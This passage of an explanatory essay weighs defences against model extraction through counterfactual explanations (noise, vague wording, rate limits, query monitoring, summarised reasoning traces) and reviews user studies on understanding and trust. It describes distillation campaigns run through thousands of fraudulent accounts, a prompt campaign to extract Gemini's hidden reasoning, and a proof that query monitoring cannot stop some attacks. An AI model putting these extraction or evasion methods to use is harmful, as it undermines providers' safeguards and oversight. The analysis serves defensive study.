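A bank that wants to help applicants could add a true but incomplete statement about approvals, such as "at your age, savings above £1,500 would have been enough". Anyone who follows it gets the loan, though the 40-year-old saves £500 more than necessary. Together with the £600 statement, it narrows the threshold to about 900 possible values, so an attacker needs ten predictions to find it instead of fourteen. FaithfulDefense explains only refusals, so it doesn't produce such statements.

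### Limiting how many explanations people get

Sokol and Flach's other suggestion, limiting the number of explanations, also keeps every statement true. A bank could stop after the first explanation, which Glass-Box does not do. It could also keep all its explanations similar, since Aïvodji and colleagues found that several different counterfactuals per query helped the attacker.

This is worst for people who can't use the first explanation. Suppose a bank also accepts applicants with a guarantor, and someone who can't save another £600 has a sister willing to be one. If the bank explains only the savings threshold, the applicant never learns about the guarantor option. Shorter explanations cause a similar problem. If the bank gives only one condition at a time, the 22-year-old with £300 might hear only about the age threshold, wait four years, and then find out about the savings threshold.

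The limit also has to be very low to stop an attack. Khouna and colleagues' method needs five requests to copy the two-split model, and it needed about 130 to copy their forest of 100 trees. If each person can get three explanations, an attacker needs two accounts to copy the small model and 44 to copy the forest. An attacker can also find the savings threshold from fourteen predictions without any explanations, so a bank would have to limit decisions too. A lender that handles only real applications could easily do this, but it would make a service like Glass-Box, which invites people to ask "What if?", much less useful.

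Large-scale attackers have had no trouble getting more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, trained their own models on answers from its language model, Claude, a practice called distillation. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of around 670 per account. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 such accounts at once, mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

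Someone can get around a limit per account by opening more accounts, so the limit's strength depends on how well the provider checks who opens them. Extra accounts are harder to open at a bank that verifies identities than on a website that asks only for an email address. Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which were commonly used to gain access.

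### Watching for suspicious queries

A service can look for customers whose queries resemble an attack and limit only those customers. The savings search is easy to recognise if one customer keeps asking about the same 40-year-old. But attackers can use realistic applicants, put the queries in a random order or send them from different accounts. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), most existing defences assume that attackers' queries fall outside the normal range of data. That assumption is wrong for attackers who have realistic records, as many of the earlier attacks did.

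Anthropic's experience also shows that this kind of detection depends on volume. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign, which totaled over 13 million exchanges, while it was still active. Someone who copies a small loan model with twenty queries leaves no such pattern, and attacks become harder to detect as they choose their queries better and need fewer of them.

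*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves that defences that work by watching queries also have a limit in principle. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from copying the model. The theorem applies to any model that can be expressed as a decision tree of polynomial size, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For these models, no efficient defence of this kind can be sound if it satisfies even a basic form of completeness.

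The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard. In one version of the problem, you have to work out which switches in a row are on. You are told whether the number of switches that are on in each of many random groups is odd or even, but some of these reports are wrong. If the problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, there are attacks that no efficient defence of this kind can stop, even though the attacker fixes all the queries in advance.

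The theorem rules out a guarantee, but monitoring may still catch some people. The theorem covers only defences that analyse the queries themselves. Anthropic identified the companies partly through network addresses, and it noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the DeepSeek accounts. A bank could give up completeness and limit how many decisions even honest customers can get, although that brings back the problem of multiple accounts.

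Defences can still make large-scale copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data that copiers collect by about 90 to 99%. Even a 99% reduction would leave 160,000 of 16 million exchanges. That may be too few to copy a large language model well, but it is far more than copying a loan model requires.

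### Summaries of a language model's reasoning

Language-model companies face a similar choice about how much to reveal. Many of their models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a competitor can train a model on that text. When OpenAI released its o1 model on 12 September 2024, it announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that users would see a summary of the reasoning rather than the full text. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for problems, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

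Google made a similar change in May 2025, when it replaced the full reasoning in AI Studio, its tool for developers, with summaries. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan complained that the change made it harder to debug prompts and understand how the model reached its results. Others added that they could no longer check whether Google was billing them for the right amount of text. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the value of the full reasoning "is clear" and that Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. He didn't mention copying. But on 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make the Gemini model reveal its full reasoning instead of the summaries.

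OpenAI returned to the subject on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which argues that protecting exact reasoning matters for cybersecurity. Three days later, O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarised its evidence that models trained on the exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than models trained on summaries. This suggests that summaries give some protection, but measuring how much they still leak would require a comparison with models trained on the answers alone. O'Shei, a developer, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what went wrong. When a model is working on its own, the full text often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions.

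It is also unclear how well the full reasoning text explains an answer. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says that most users can't make sense of the full text and that summaries are probably easier to understand. He questions whether either the text or a summary reflects what happens inside the model. A summary could therefore describe the reasoning text correctly and still explain the answer poorly.

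The summaries also lack the guarantee that comes with a FaithfulDefense rule. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a different model summarizes Claude's reasoning and keeps the key ideas. Users pay for the full length of the original reasoning, but no setting shows it to them, so they can't check whether the summary keeps those ideas.

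## Whether people can still understand and act on the explanation

People use explanations of automated decisions for three main tasks: predicting what the model will do in another case, finding a change that would alter the decision, and contesting a wrong decision. These tasks need different amounts of numerical precision, so hiding a threshold can spoil an explanation for one task but barely affect its usefulness for another.

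Several research groups have tested how well people understand exact values, categories and ranges. In each study below, the researchers chose the form of the explanation to inform the reader. None tested deliberate hiding, so the results apply to it only by inference.

### How much precision each task needs

Predicting decisions requires the least detail from an explanation. If the 40-year-old with £400 wonders whether a friend with £3,000 would get the loan, "slightly more savings" suggests that the friend would. Suppose the reader takes the phrase to mean £100 more and puts the threshold at £500. If savings are spread evenly up to £10,000, as in the earlier calculations, the reader still predicts the decision correctly for 95% of applicants over 25. A surrogate model using the same threshold would make the same predictions, so its fidelity for this group would also be 95%. Making a single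 explanation less informative for someone copying the model therefore also makes it less informative for a customer who wants to predict decisions.

Applicants need a savings figure that is high enough for approval and preferably not much higher than necessary. "Save a little more" gives them no target. If the 40-year-old saves £50 a month and reapplies after every £100, the bank will refuse six more times, the last time at exactly £1,000, before approving the application at £1,100. An applicant told that £1,500 would be enough has to save for 22 months instead of about 12, but needs to apply only once.

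Saying "slightly older" instead of giving the exact age harms applicants less than hiding any other threshold, because they can't change their age even if they know the threshold.

How precise an explanation must be for someone to contest a decision depends on what went wrong. Someone who suspects age discrimination only needs the explanation to include the word "older". If an applicant has £4,000 in savings but the bank has recorded £400, they can spot the mistake from "above £1,000" but not from "slightly more savings", because the threshold might be £4,500. The bank could solve this by printing the £400 it has on file, which reveals nothing about the model. But if the bank refuses someone with £1,200 because of a processing error, that person can detect the error only if the explanation gives a fairly exact threshold.

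The table compares four replies to the 40-year-old. The figures are calculations for the invented bank.

| Reply | Predictions right, applicants over 25 | Result of following it | Exposes a record of £400 instead of £4,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings above £1,000 | 100% | Approval | Yes |
| Savings above £1,500 would be enough | 95% or more | Approval, after saving £500 too much | Yes |
| Savings above £930 (with noise) | 99% | Refusal at £950 | Yes |
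| Slightly more savings | 95% if the reader guesses £500 | Depends on the guess | No |

The noisy figure is useful for predicting and for checking records, but it leads this applicant to reapply too early. The phrase is always true, but the applicant has to guess a target and can't use the phrase to find the faulty record.

### Numbers, categories and labels

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) gave 127 people the prediction task. They invented an app called SafeLimit that assesses whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It uses three numerical features (units of alcohol, body weight and drinking time) and two categorical ones (sex and whether the stomach is full or empty).

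Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

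Over both phases, the counterfactual group got 63.6% of the answers right, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Guessing between "over" and "under" would have given about 50%, so even people who had seen dozens of exact values remained poor at predicting the app's output. On this evidence, hiding the numbers would lower readers' accuracy by less than five percentage points. The drop could be larger for the loan model, whose thresholds are the same for everybody. SafeLimit combines all five features in a formula, so the number of drinks that puts one person over the limit doesn't apply to the next.

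The type of feature mattered more than the explanation. Between the two phases, people got better at the cases about sex and stomach fullness, whichever type of explanation they saw, but not at those about units, weight or drinking time. In the second phase, accuracy for sex was nearly one standard deviation higher than for weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values explains this, since the cases contained 60 different drinking times and 36 weights but only two values each for sex and stomach fullness. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds experiments with 136 and 211 people and again concludes that categorical features are easier to understand.

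That seems to favour words over numbers, and Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022) built a method around this idea in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*. Their program finds an ordinary counterfactual and then replaces its numbers with words. One version calls every value above the median "high" and the rest "low", while the other writes "higher" or "lower". They suggest that such explanations may also suit cases where model extraction is a concern, which makes this one of the few proposals to connect users' understanding with model copying. But they tested only whether the program could produce suitable counterfactuals, and did not show any to users.

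It is doubtful that the experiment's results apply to the method. In SafeLimit, a stomach has only two states, and the app calculates with those. Savings described as "high" can still have thousands of values, and the bank's model still decides at £1,000. Suppose that half of the population has less than £900, so that "high" starts just above that. A person who moves from £400 to £950 has gone from low to high, and the bank still refuses. For an applicant who already has £950, the program has no change to describe, because £950 and £1,001 are both high. In tests on seven datasets, Warren, Smyth and Keane could convert every changed feature for only about 39% of cases. Saying "higher" avoids this problem but doesn't give even a rough size. The researchers point out that a system can add the original numbers for users who want them, but that would undo the protection.

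*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) compared labels with numbers more directly, but for a different kind of tool. The researchers showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about software that scans a draft post, highlights details that could identify the writer, and estimates how many people the post could describe. One of the five designs gave the raw number, and another gave only "low", "moderate" or "high" risk. Each participant saw three strips and wrote about what happened to the character next.

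Some participants praised the simple labels. Others imagined characters who kept editing because they didn't know what would make the post safe, and one wrote that the character would want "word suggestions, not hints". The characters could see which details were risky, but not how far to change them. Similarly, an applicant told they need "slightly more savings" doesn't know how much more to save.

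Some participants also misread the numbers. One took an estimate of 20 matching people to mean a 1 in 20 chance of identification, and another took 100 matching people to be the maximum risk score. Only designs with numbers caused such misreadings, but complaints about missing context appeared in 83 of the 132 stories and were not limited to the labels. Participants showed no significant preference for any design. Krsek and colleagues recommend giving the number and a plain-language label together, much as the studies of climate and intelligence reports favoured printing the range beside the word. They collected imagined reactions and did not observe anyone using the tool. The labels were also meant to make the estimate readable, not to keep the number secret.

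### Ranges and single values in a loan decision

The best evidence on whether people can find a change that would reverse a decision comes from VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*. They asked 252 Americans to imagine that a lender had refused them. A random forest trained on public loan records made the decisions. Half of the explanations gave a single set of values that would lead to approval, such as an applicant income of $854. The others gave a range for each feature, such as $412 to $1,013, and any application within all the ranges was certain to be approved.

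Each participant answered twelve questions, four of each kind:

- which of three changes was most likely to get the application approved;
- whether the model would approve a new application;
- which feature of an approved application, if it changed slightly, was most likely to cause a refusal.

People shown ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people shown single values. Guessing would probably have produced a little over four correct answers, so the single values helped little. People shown ranges scored higher on all three kinds of question. They also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.33 out of 25 compared with 13.49, and reported more satisfaction and trust.

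Participants' comments suggest why. With single values, 45 of 125 judged an application by how close it was to the example, which is unreliable because a nearby application can be on the wrong side of a threshold. With ranges, 59 of 127 checked whether the application's values fell inside them.

VanNostrand and colleagues also presented the explanations as a table, sentences or number lines. The format made no significant difference to understanding, though people took about eight minutes to answer with the sentences and six with the number lines. The sentences contained all the numbers, so the experiment did not test verbal quantifiers.

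The experiment also did not compare exact thresholds with blurred ones. "Had your savings been above £1,000" is a range by the experiment's definition, because every value above £1,000 leads to approval. The single value in the experiment corresponds to "had your savings been £1,400", which leaves the reader unsure whether £1,300 would be enough. The result is a reason to tell people where approvals begin and end, which a bank hides when it blurs a threshold.

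The closest thing to evidence on contesting decisions comes from the participants' comments. Sixty-nine of the 252 participants questioned why the model suggested particular values, such as a larger loan, and a few wondered whether the lender was "predatory" or "sketchy". They could object to strange rules because the explanations showed them. If the lender gave only vague suggestions, "a slightly larger loan" would still look strange, but "slightly more income" could hide an upper limit on income.

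### The house-price study

Röber and colleagues tested ranges on another task, estimating the prices of Dutch houses. They recruited 236 people through Amazon's crowdworking site and assigned each to one of four groups. One group received no explanations, another received scores for the importance of each feature, a third saw single-value counterfactuals, and the fourth saw ranges. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes to a house that would lower the model's predicted price by €50,000. Each range covered a tenth of the feature's full span. Within each group that received explanations, some people saw sentences, some saw tables and some saw pictures.

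The experiment had three parts:

1. In 20 trials, participants saw ten features of a house, the model's predicted price and the explanation. They estimated the true price and then learned what it was.
2. In another 20 trials, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. The explanation came afterwards.
3. In 30 trials without feedback, they chose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price. In half of these trials, three of the ten features were missing. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

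The table shows how much smaller the errors were in the first part than in the same part for the group without explanations. The differences are in standard deviations of the errors, after a statistical adjustment to their distribution.

| Explanation | Reduction in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single values | 0.123 | 0.079 |
| Ranges | 0.164 | below 0.05 |

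Only explanations that gave ranges were significantly better than no explanation. Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior to the other types, but they found no significant differences between the types. Ranges and single values differed by only 0.041 standard deviations, so the study is weak evidence for preferring ranges.

The second part is the closest of the three to the prediction task, and no explanation helped there. The groups did not differ significantly at estimating either the true price or the model's prediction. The gain in the first part may therefore have come partly from people relying more on the model's estimate, which they could see, without understanding the model any better.

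The third part measured demonstrated trust by how often people let the model decide. The group with ranges did so significantly more often than the group without explanations, and the other two groups did not. The log-odds coefficient was 3.989, which multiplies the odds of choosing the model by about 54. A person who would otherwise choose the model half the time would choose it about 98% of the time. That figure is for a typical person in the statistical model, and the difference between the group averages can be much smaller if people vary a lot.

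The effect disappeared when features were missing. All groups then chose the model at similar rates, more than half of the time. The missing information was about the house, not the explanation, so this did not test hidden thresholds either.

Relying on the model was mostly sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they can't tell whether ranges help people notice when a model deserves less trust. They also didn't ask participants to find a change that would alter the model's output or to contest a decision.

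### Ranges chosen to inform and ranges chosen to conceal

The ranges in both studies consisted of values that would produce the stated outcome. A concealing range contains the threshold, so some of its values lead to refusal. If a bank's savings threshold is £1,000 and it tells applicants the threshold is "between £500 and £1,500", half of those values are too low. A reader who checks whether their savings fall inside the range, as many of VanNostrand's participants did, might stop saving at £600 and be refused again. These experiments therefore don't show that a concealing range would help anyone.

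Informative ranges may also reveal more to an attacker than single values do. An attacker who sees a range learns the decision for every application inside it, and the ends of the range may lie close to the model's thresholds. The ranges helped participants work out which value was nearest to a threshold, as the questions about the most sensitive feature required, and they would help an attacker do the same.

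The promise that savings above £1,500 would be enough hides the exact threshold but keeps the guarantee that made ranges useful. However, the applicant saves more than necessary and can't tell how far their savings could fall before the decision changed. Someone who has saved £1,500 and then spends £300 on a car repair doesn't know that £1,200 is still enough. Neither study tested a guarantee with this kind of margin.

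### Omissions that readers don't notice

Readers can allow for missing information only if they notice it is missing. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Kacper Sokol, who built Glass-Box with Peter Flach, was one of the researchers.

Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. One was a counterfactual stating that a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be judged from the explanation. The counterfactual, for example, didn't show whether glucose and body mass index were the most important features, because a counterfactual lists the features that would have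 to change without ranking them.

When shown counterfactuals, 53% of participants correctly judged a statement that the explanation gave them enough information to judge, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't judge another statement from it. Explanations that were easier to understand were also more misleading. When shown a chart of how two features affected the prediction, 85% understood it, but significantly fewer people noticed what it left out than with counterfactuals.

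People who misjudged the information missing from the explanations were more confident than those who recognised that it was missing. When the explanations did contain the information, the people who were right were more confident. This fits the loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, in which more confident participants also scored higher, because the questions in that experiment were about what the explanations said.

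Xuan and colleagues used accurate explanations with exact values. But if six in ten readers miss the limits of an accurate counterfactual, a bank can't assume that they will see the limits of one it has deliberately weakened. The method of hiding probably matters. An applicant who reads "slightly more savings" can see that a number is missing and knows to ask for it, whereas a statement that the bank refuses everyone with savings below £600 looks complete, and so does a noisy figure of £930.

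## Satisfaction and trust when values are noisy or vague

A reader who doesn't notice what an explanation leaves out may be perfectly happy with it. Satisfaction means how content people say they are with an explanation, usually on a scale of about one to five. It is easy to measure but also easy to confuse with trust, which comes in three kinds:

- Reported trust is what people state in a questionnaire, for example by agreeing that they can rely on the bank's explanations.
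- Demonstrated trust shows in what people do, such as saving towards the stated figure or accepting a refusal without an appeal.
- Warranted trust is trust that the system deserves. People have it if they rely on the system when it is right and question it when it is wrong.

Suppose the bank refuses 100 people over 25 because of their savings, but ten of them have more than the £1,000 threshold and the bank has recorded the wrong amount. If the letters state the threshold, those ten can see the mistake and appeal, and the other ninety accept the refusal. If the letters instead say "You came close, and slightly more savings would have been enough", people may like them better and say they trust the bank more. But nobody can tell from this letter that a record is wrong, so all 100 accept the refusal. Satisfaction, reported trust and demonstrated trust have all gone up, but the only change in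 behaviour is that the ten people who should have appealed did not.

In experiments, satisfaction and trust have also not always risen with understanding. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) describe two cases in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. In a study by van der Waa and colleagues, counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve prediction accuracy compared with simpler approaches. In a study by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals improved people's understanding of a model's decisions but did not reliably raise their confidence or trust in it.

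It also matters when users are asked how satisfied they are. *Data-Driven Solutions to Bottlenecks in Natural Language Generation*, a doctoral thesis by Biran (2017), reviews earlier work on systems that recommend films and other products. One survey it cites distinguishes persuasive explanations, which make users more likely to follow the system, from effective ones, which help them decide better. The thesis also cites Bilgic and Mooney, who objected that researchers had often measured persuasiveness, when a good justification should leave people satisfied after they have consumed the item. For a loan, that would mean asking applicants how satisfied they are after they have saved the money and reapplied, because on the day the letter arrives a figure of £930 looks as good as one of £1,000.

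### The claim that "slightly older" pleases users

Sokol and Flach took this claim from the 2014 workshop paper by Biran and McKeown. A search did not find the text of that paper, so the claim has not been checked against it. It is unclear whether the paper reported an experiment, how many people took part, or whether anyone compared words with numbers.

Two later works credit the same claim to other people. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) write that earlier research had shown that replacing numbers with expressions such as "high" and "strong" enhances satisfaction. They cite three sources, and Biran's thesis, which builds on the 2014 paper, cites the same three. If Biran and McKeown had tested the claim themselves in 2014, they would probably have cited their own result.

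The three sources give the claim little support:

- Druzdzel, in *Qualitative Verbal Explanations in Bayesian Belief Networks* (1996), describes ways for a program to explain in ordinary words a Bayesian network, which is a model of how probabilities depend on one another. Biran's thesis says that Druzdzel provided no evaluation of his proposal, a few pages before citing him as evidence about satisfaction.
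- Herlocker and colleagues (2000) did measure satisfaction, with different ways of justifying a film recommendation. By Biran's account, people preferred simple justifications, such as the ratings that similar users had given, or a histogram of those ratings. That is a result in favour of simplicity, and some of the winning explanations consisted of numbers.
- Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), write that experiments have shown that people understand verbal expressions of probability better than numbers. This concerns understanding, not satisfaction. The climate-report experiments, in which readers took "very unlikely" to mean about 33%, are a reason to doubt it as a general rule.

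None of these accounts describes a comparison between "slightly older" and "older than 25". Findings about probabilities seem to have become a finding about feature values as the claim passed from paper to paper.

Druzdzel's program also showed its numbers alongside the words. Lacave and Díez quote a sample from his earlier work: "Cold is very unlikely (p=0.08)". In a separate literature review, *Verbal uncertainty expressions*, Druzdzel says that people prefer verbal expressions in certain situations. The proposed reasons are that words better reflect information that isn't numerical, avoid a misleading impression of precision, and are easier to deal with. The first two reasons apply to a doctor who has only a rough sense of how likely a disease is, but not to a bank whose threshold is exactly £1,000.

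### An experiment with share prices

The 2017 paper also reports an experiment. Biran and McKeown trained a model to predict whether a company's share price would be higher or lower after ten business days. It used 23 features, such as recent returns and the ratio of price to earnings, and was right 58.5% of the time on the day after its training data ended. They then took its predictions for 487 large American companies on 7 July 2016 and prepared four versions of each:

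- the prediction alone;
- the prediction with a graphic of how strongly the main features had affected it;
- the prediction with a text;
- the prediction with both.

The text grouped the features by role. It might say that a feature showed "typical evidence in support of the prediction", or that evidence that usually supports such a prediction was missing. It also included Wikipedia definitions of some features.

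Thirty-three people from a crowdsourcing site, with no special experience in investment or machine learning, answered 1,948 questions, or one for each company in each version. They decided whether to buy or avoid the shares without knowing the company's name. They also said whether the information had helped and rated their satisfaction from one to five. The two people who made the most virtual money won a bonus.

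| Shown with the prediction | Satisfaction | Said it helped | Agreed with the model | Right choices | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.54 | 45.8% | 85.2% | 23.9% | 1.71% |
| Graphic | 3.17 | 78.4% | 81.9% | 28.7% | 2.10% |
| Text | 3.21 | 75.4% | 84.0% | 29.1% | 2.79% |
| Graphic and text | 3.38 | 84.4% | 81.3% | 32.2% | 2.42% |

People were more satisfied with any explanation than with none, and adding the text to the graphic raised satisfaction significantly. The experiment's closest test of words against quantities was the comparison between the text and the graphic, neither of which stated a threshold. The difference of 0.04 points was not significant. The text also contained definitions that the graphic lacked, so even a much higher score for the text would not have shown that people like vague wording. On this evidence, a designer might add words to an explanation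 that already shows quantities, but the evidence does not support removing the quantities.

People who saw an explanation were more satisfied, but their demonstrated trust was lower, as they agreed with the model slightly less often. Biran and McKeown take this as a good sign because it suggests that the explanations helped people see when the model was wrong. People who saw an explanation also made the right choice more often.

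That improvement looks weaker because all four groups did worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Biran and McKeown also report what fraction of purchases were right and what fraction of the rising shares people bought. These figures imply that about 79% of the shares rose, so anyone who bought everything would have been right 79% of the time. People who saw only the prediction bought about 22% of the shares, and those who saw both explanations bought about 31%. Buying that many more at random would have raised accuracy by about five of the eight percentage points that the explanations appeared to add. Even the group with both explanations did worse than if it had picked the same number of shares at random.

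The agreement figures are also puzzling. Biran and McKeown say that the model predicted roughly as many rises as falls. If so, people who bought only 22% of the shares could have agreed with it at most about 72% of the time, not the reported 85%. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people like explanations, but poor evidence that explanations helped them rely on the model more wisely.

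### What goes with a high satisfaction rating

Domnich and colleagues studied satisfaction with counterfactuals. They used 30 invented scenarios, based on the output of real explanation programs. In one, a divorced 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week would need to raise her education from high school to a bachelor's degree to earn above the average salary. They made some scenarios deliberately poor so that the ratings would cover a wide range. Of the 206 people who rated the scenarios, the researchers excluded ten who failed several quality checks, which left 5,880 sets of ratings.

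Each person rated overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Feasibility was whether the suggested change was realistic, and trust was whether people believed the change would produce the promised result. The others were completeness, consistency, fairness, complexity and how well people felt they understood the phrasing.

Feasibility and trust were the best predictors of satisfaction. On a six-point scale, one extra point for either was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction, with the other ratings held constant. An extra point for completeness was associated with 0.17 points more. Consistency and complexity had smaller positive effects, fairness had almost none, and understanding the phrasing had a slightly negative one. Together, the seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five still explained 58%, and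 completeness became the strongest predictor.

Trust in this study means, narrowly, how far raters believed that someone who did what the explanation says would get the other result. This is close to a guess at recourse validity. The raters could not check this, so an explanation could score highly on trust and still be wrong.

The study didn't compare exact values with blurred ones, so the entries in this table are inferences from the definitions, which give some idea of what hiding a threshold would do.

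| Reply to the 40-year-old with £400 | Feasibility | Trust | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings above £930 (noise) | About the same as for £1,000 | The same, until the bank refuses again | The same |
| Savings above £1,230 (noise and padding) | Lower, because it takes longer to save | The same | The same |
| Slightly more savings | Higher if the reader imagines a small sum, lower if the reader wants a target | Unclear | Lower, because the amount is missing |

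Noise would probably not lower satisfaction at first reading, since the applicant can't tell from the figure £930 that it is wrong. Vague wording could raise or lower satisfaction. If "slightly more savings" lost one point for completeness but gained one for feasibility, the model would predict a net gain of about 0.19 points. The applicant might then like the phrase because it makes the task sound easier than it is. For example, someone who imagines saving another £100 will find the advice very feasible, but the bank requires more than £600.

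Extra conditions might also please people. Domnich and colleagues cite a finding by Zemla and colleagues that people preferred explanations that combined several causes, even when the added causes weren't factual. An applicant might therefore prefer a FaithfulDefense rule that mentions age and open loans to one that mentions only savings, even though the added conditions played no part in the decision.

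These predictions aren't very reliable, because the same people gave all the ratings. Their ratings of feasibility, trust, completeness, consistency and fairness tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that they rated each explanation on a general impression. The study therefore can't show that making an explanation more feasible would make people more satisfied. Raters with a medical background or machine learning experience also had different rating patterns from the rest, and nobody in the study faced the consequences of the advice, so a bank's customers might not respond like this group.

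### Whether noise costs trust

Sokol and Flach warn that users may lose trust if an explanation of the same event can change over time or depends on a random factor. They offer no experiment, but the argument is that a user who sees two different answers to the same question will take the difference as a fault and trust the system less.

Whether the answers differ depends on the type of noise. With fresh Laplace noise of scale £100, the thresholds in two letters about the same case would differ by more than £50 about three times in four, and by more than £100 about 55% of the time.

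Most applicants get only one letter, however, so they would have to compare it with someone else's. Sokol and Flach saw some signs that people might do this, though only through informal observation. Visitors who tried Glass-Box tended to apply an explanation of one person's case to similar people, although the explanations weren't meant for that. A reader with this habit would be surprised if their own letter said £930 and a friend's said £1,070.

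People don't necessarily reject a number because it contains a random error. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan describe an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which a film-recommendation system showed users predicted ratings while they rated films. The system randomly raised some predictions, lowered others and left the rest unchanged. Users' own ratings moved in the same direction as the changes, which is a form of demonstrated trust despite the noise. But people can be influenced by a number and still come to think less of the system that produced it. Film ratings also have no correct value that would reveal the error, whereas an applicant who follows a wrong savings figure finds out when the application is refused.

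The last step, that people who see a fault will trust less, is plausible, but the film experiment doesn't test it. Whether trust falls may also depend on what people think caused the difference. Someone who sees different thresholds in two letters could attribute this to carelessness, discrimination, or a rule that changed between March and June.

Noise can also make real faults in the model harder to catch, regardless of how users feel about it. Glass-Box takes its explanations directly from the model, so if two of them contradict each other, something is wrong with the model, and Sokol and Flach say users should report it. For example, a tree might refuse someone for having too much in savings. Fresh noise produces contradictions even when the model is sound, so customers would report faults that don't exist, and the bank might start ignoring reports of real ones.

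### Noise that nobody notices

A bank can avoid most of these contradictions by fixing the noise once for each model. Every applicant is then told £930, so friends who compare letters see the same figure. But an applicant who saves £950 and applies again gets a second refusal, which again states that savings above £930 would have been enough. This is a worse contradiction than two different figures, because the letter is plainly false about the person reading it. If the bank drew fresh noise for each letter, the second letter would state a figure above £950 about 70% of the time, and the applicant might conclude that the bank had raised its requirement.

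Fixed noise also gives everyone the same error. If the stated figure is too low, applicants will complain at about the same time, and those who compare their complaints will soon discover the error.

Even if nobody ever noticed, the trust that the bank kept would be misplaced, because applicants would be relying on a number the bank knew to be wrong. A questionnaire sent with the first letter would probably show no harm from noise to reported trust, and a study counting how many people started saving towards £930 would show no harm to demonstrated trust either. To detect the damage, researchers would have to let people follow the advice, tell them the result, and then measure whether they trusted the next explanation.

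Drawing the fixed noise only from the positive half of the distribution solves part of the problem. An applicant told by letter that savings above £1,100 would have been enough can safely believe it. Domnich and colleagues measured this belief as trust. However, an applicant who assumes £1,100 is the minimum is still mistaken, and may find out when a colleague with £1,050 gets the loan. This is less harmful than being refused, but the applicant may have spent two extra months saving £100 they didn't need, and may consider that just as bad.

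### Telling users that a figure is approximate

The bank could also admit that the figure is inexact. Sokol and Flach recommend that designers always tell users how much an explanation can vary. Admitting it would weaken protection only slightly, since an attacker who knows the margin of error still needs about ten predictions, but the effect on users is harder to predict.

The wording of such a notice seems to matter. In the film study by Herlocker and colleagues, as Biran describes it, explanations that used ideas from machine learning, such as the model's confidence, satisfied people less than no explanation. A simple statement of the system's past performance was among the most satisfying. A bank might therefore do better to write "nine out of ten people who followed this advice got the loan" than to print a margin of error. Both show that the advice can fail, but the first does so by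 describing what happened to other applicants. This is a guess based on a study of films, where bad advice does little harm.

A notice could lower reported trust and still help applicants. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that a model that states its uncertainty is more trustworthy, because the user can judge when to ignore it. This argument concerns whether trust is warranted, rather than how much trust users report. If a letter says "about £930, and possibly up to £300 more", a cautious applicant can save £1,230 before reapplying, and one who urgently needs the loan can try sooner, knowing that the bank may refuse. Both would make better decisions than if the letter had said only £930, even though they would trust the figure less.

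The width of the range also matters. Cresswell reports that when a model gives people a set of possible answers, they do better on their tasks if the set is small. A bank that wants to conceal its threshold has a reason to make the range wide, which makes the notice less useful. Ranges raised trust in the loan and house-price studies, but those ranges weren't meant to conceal anything.

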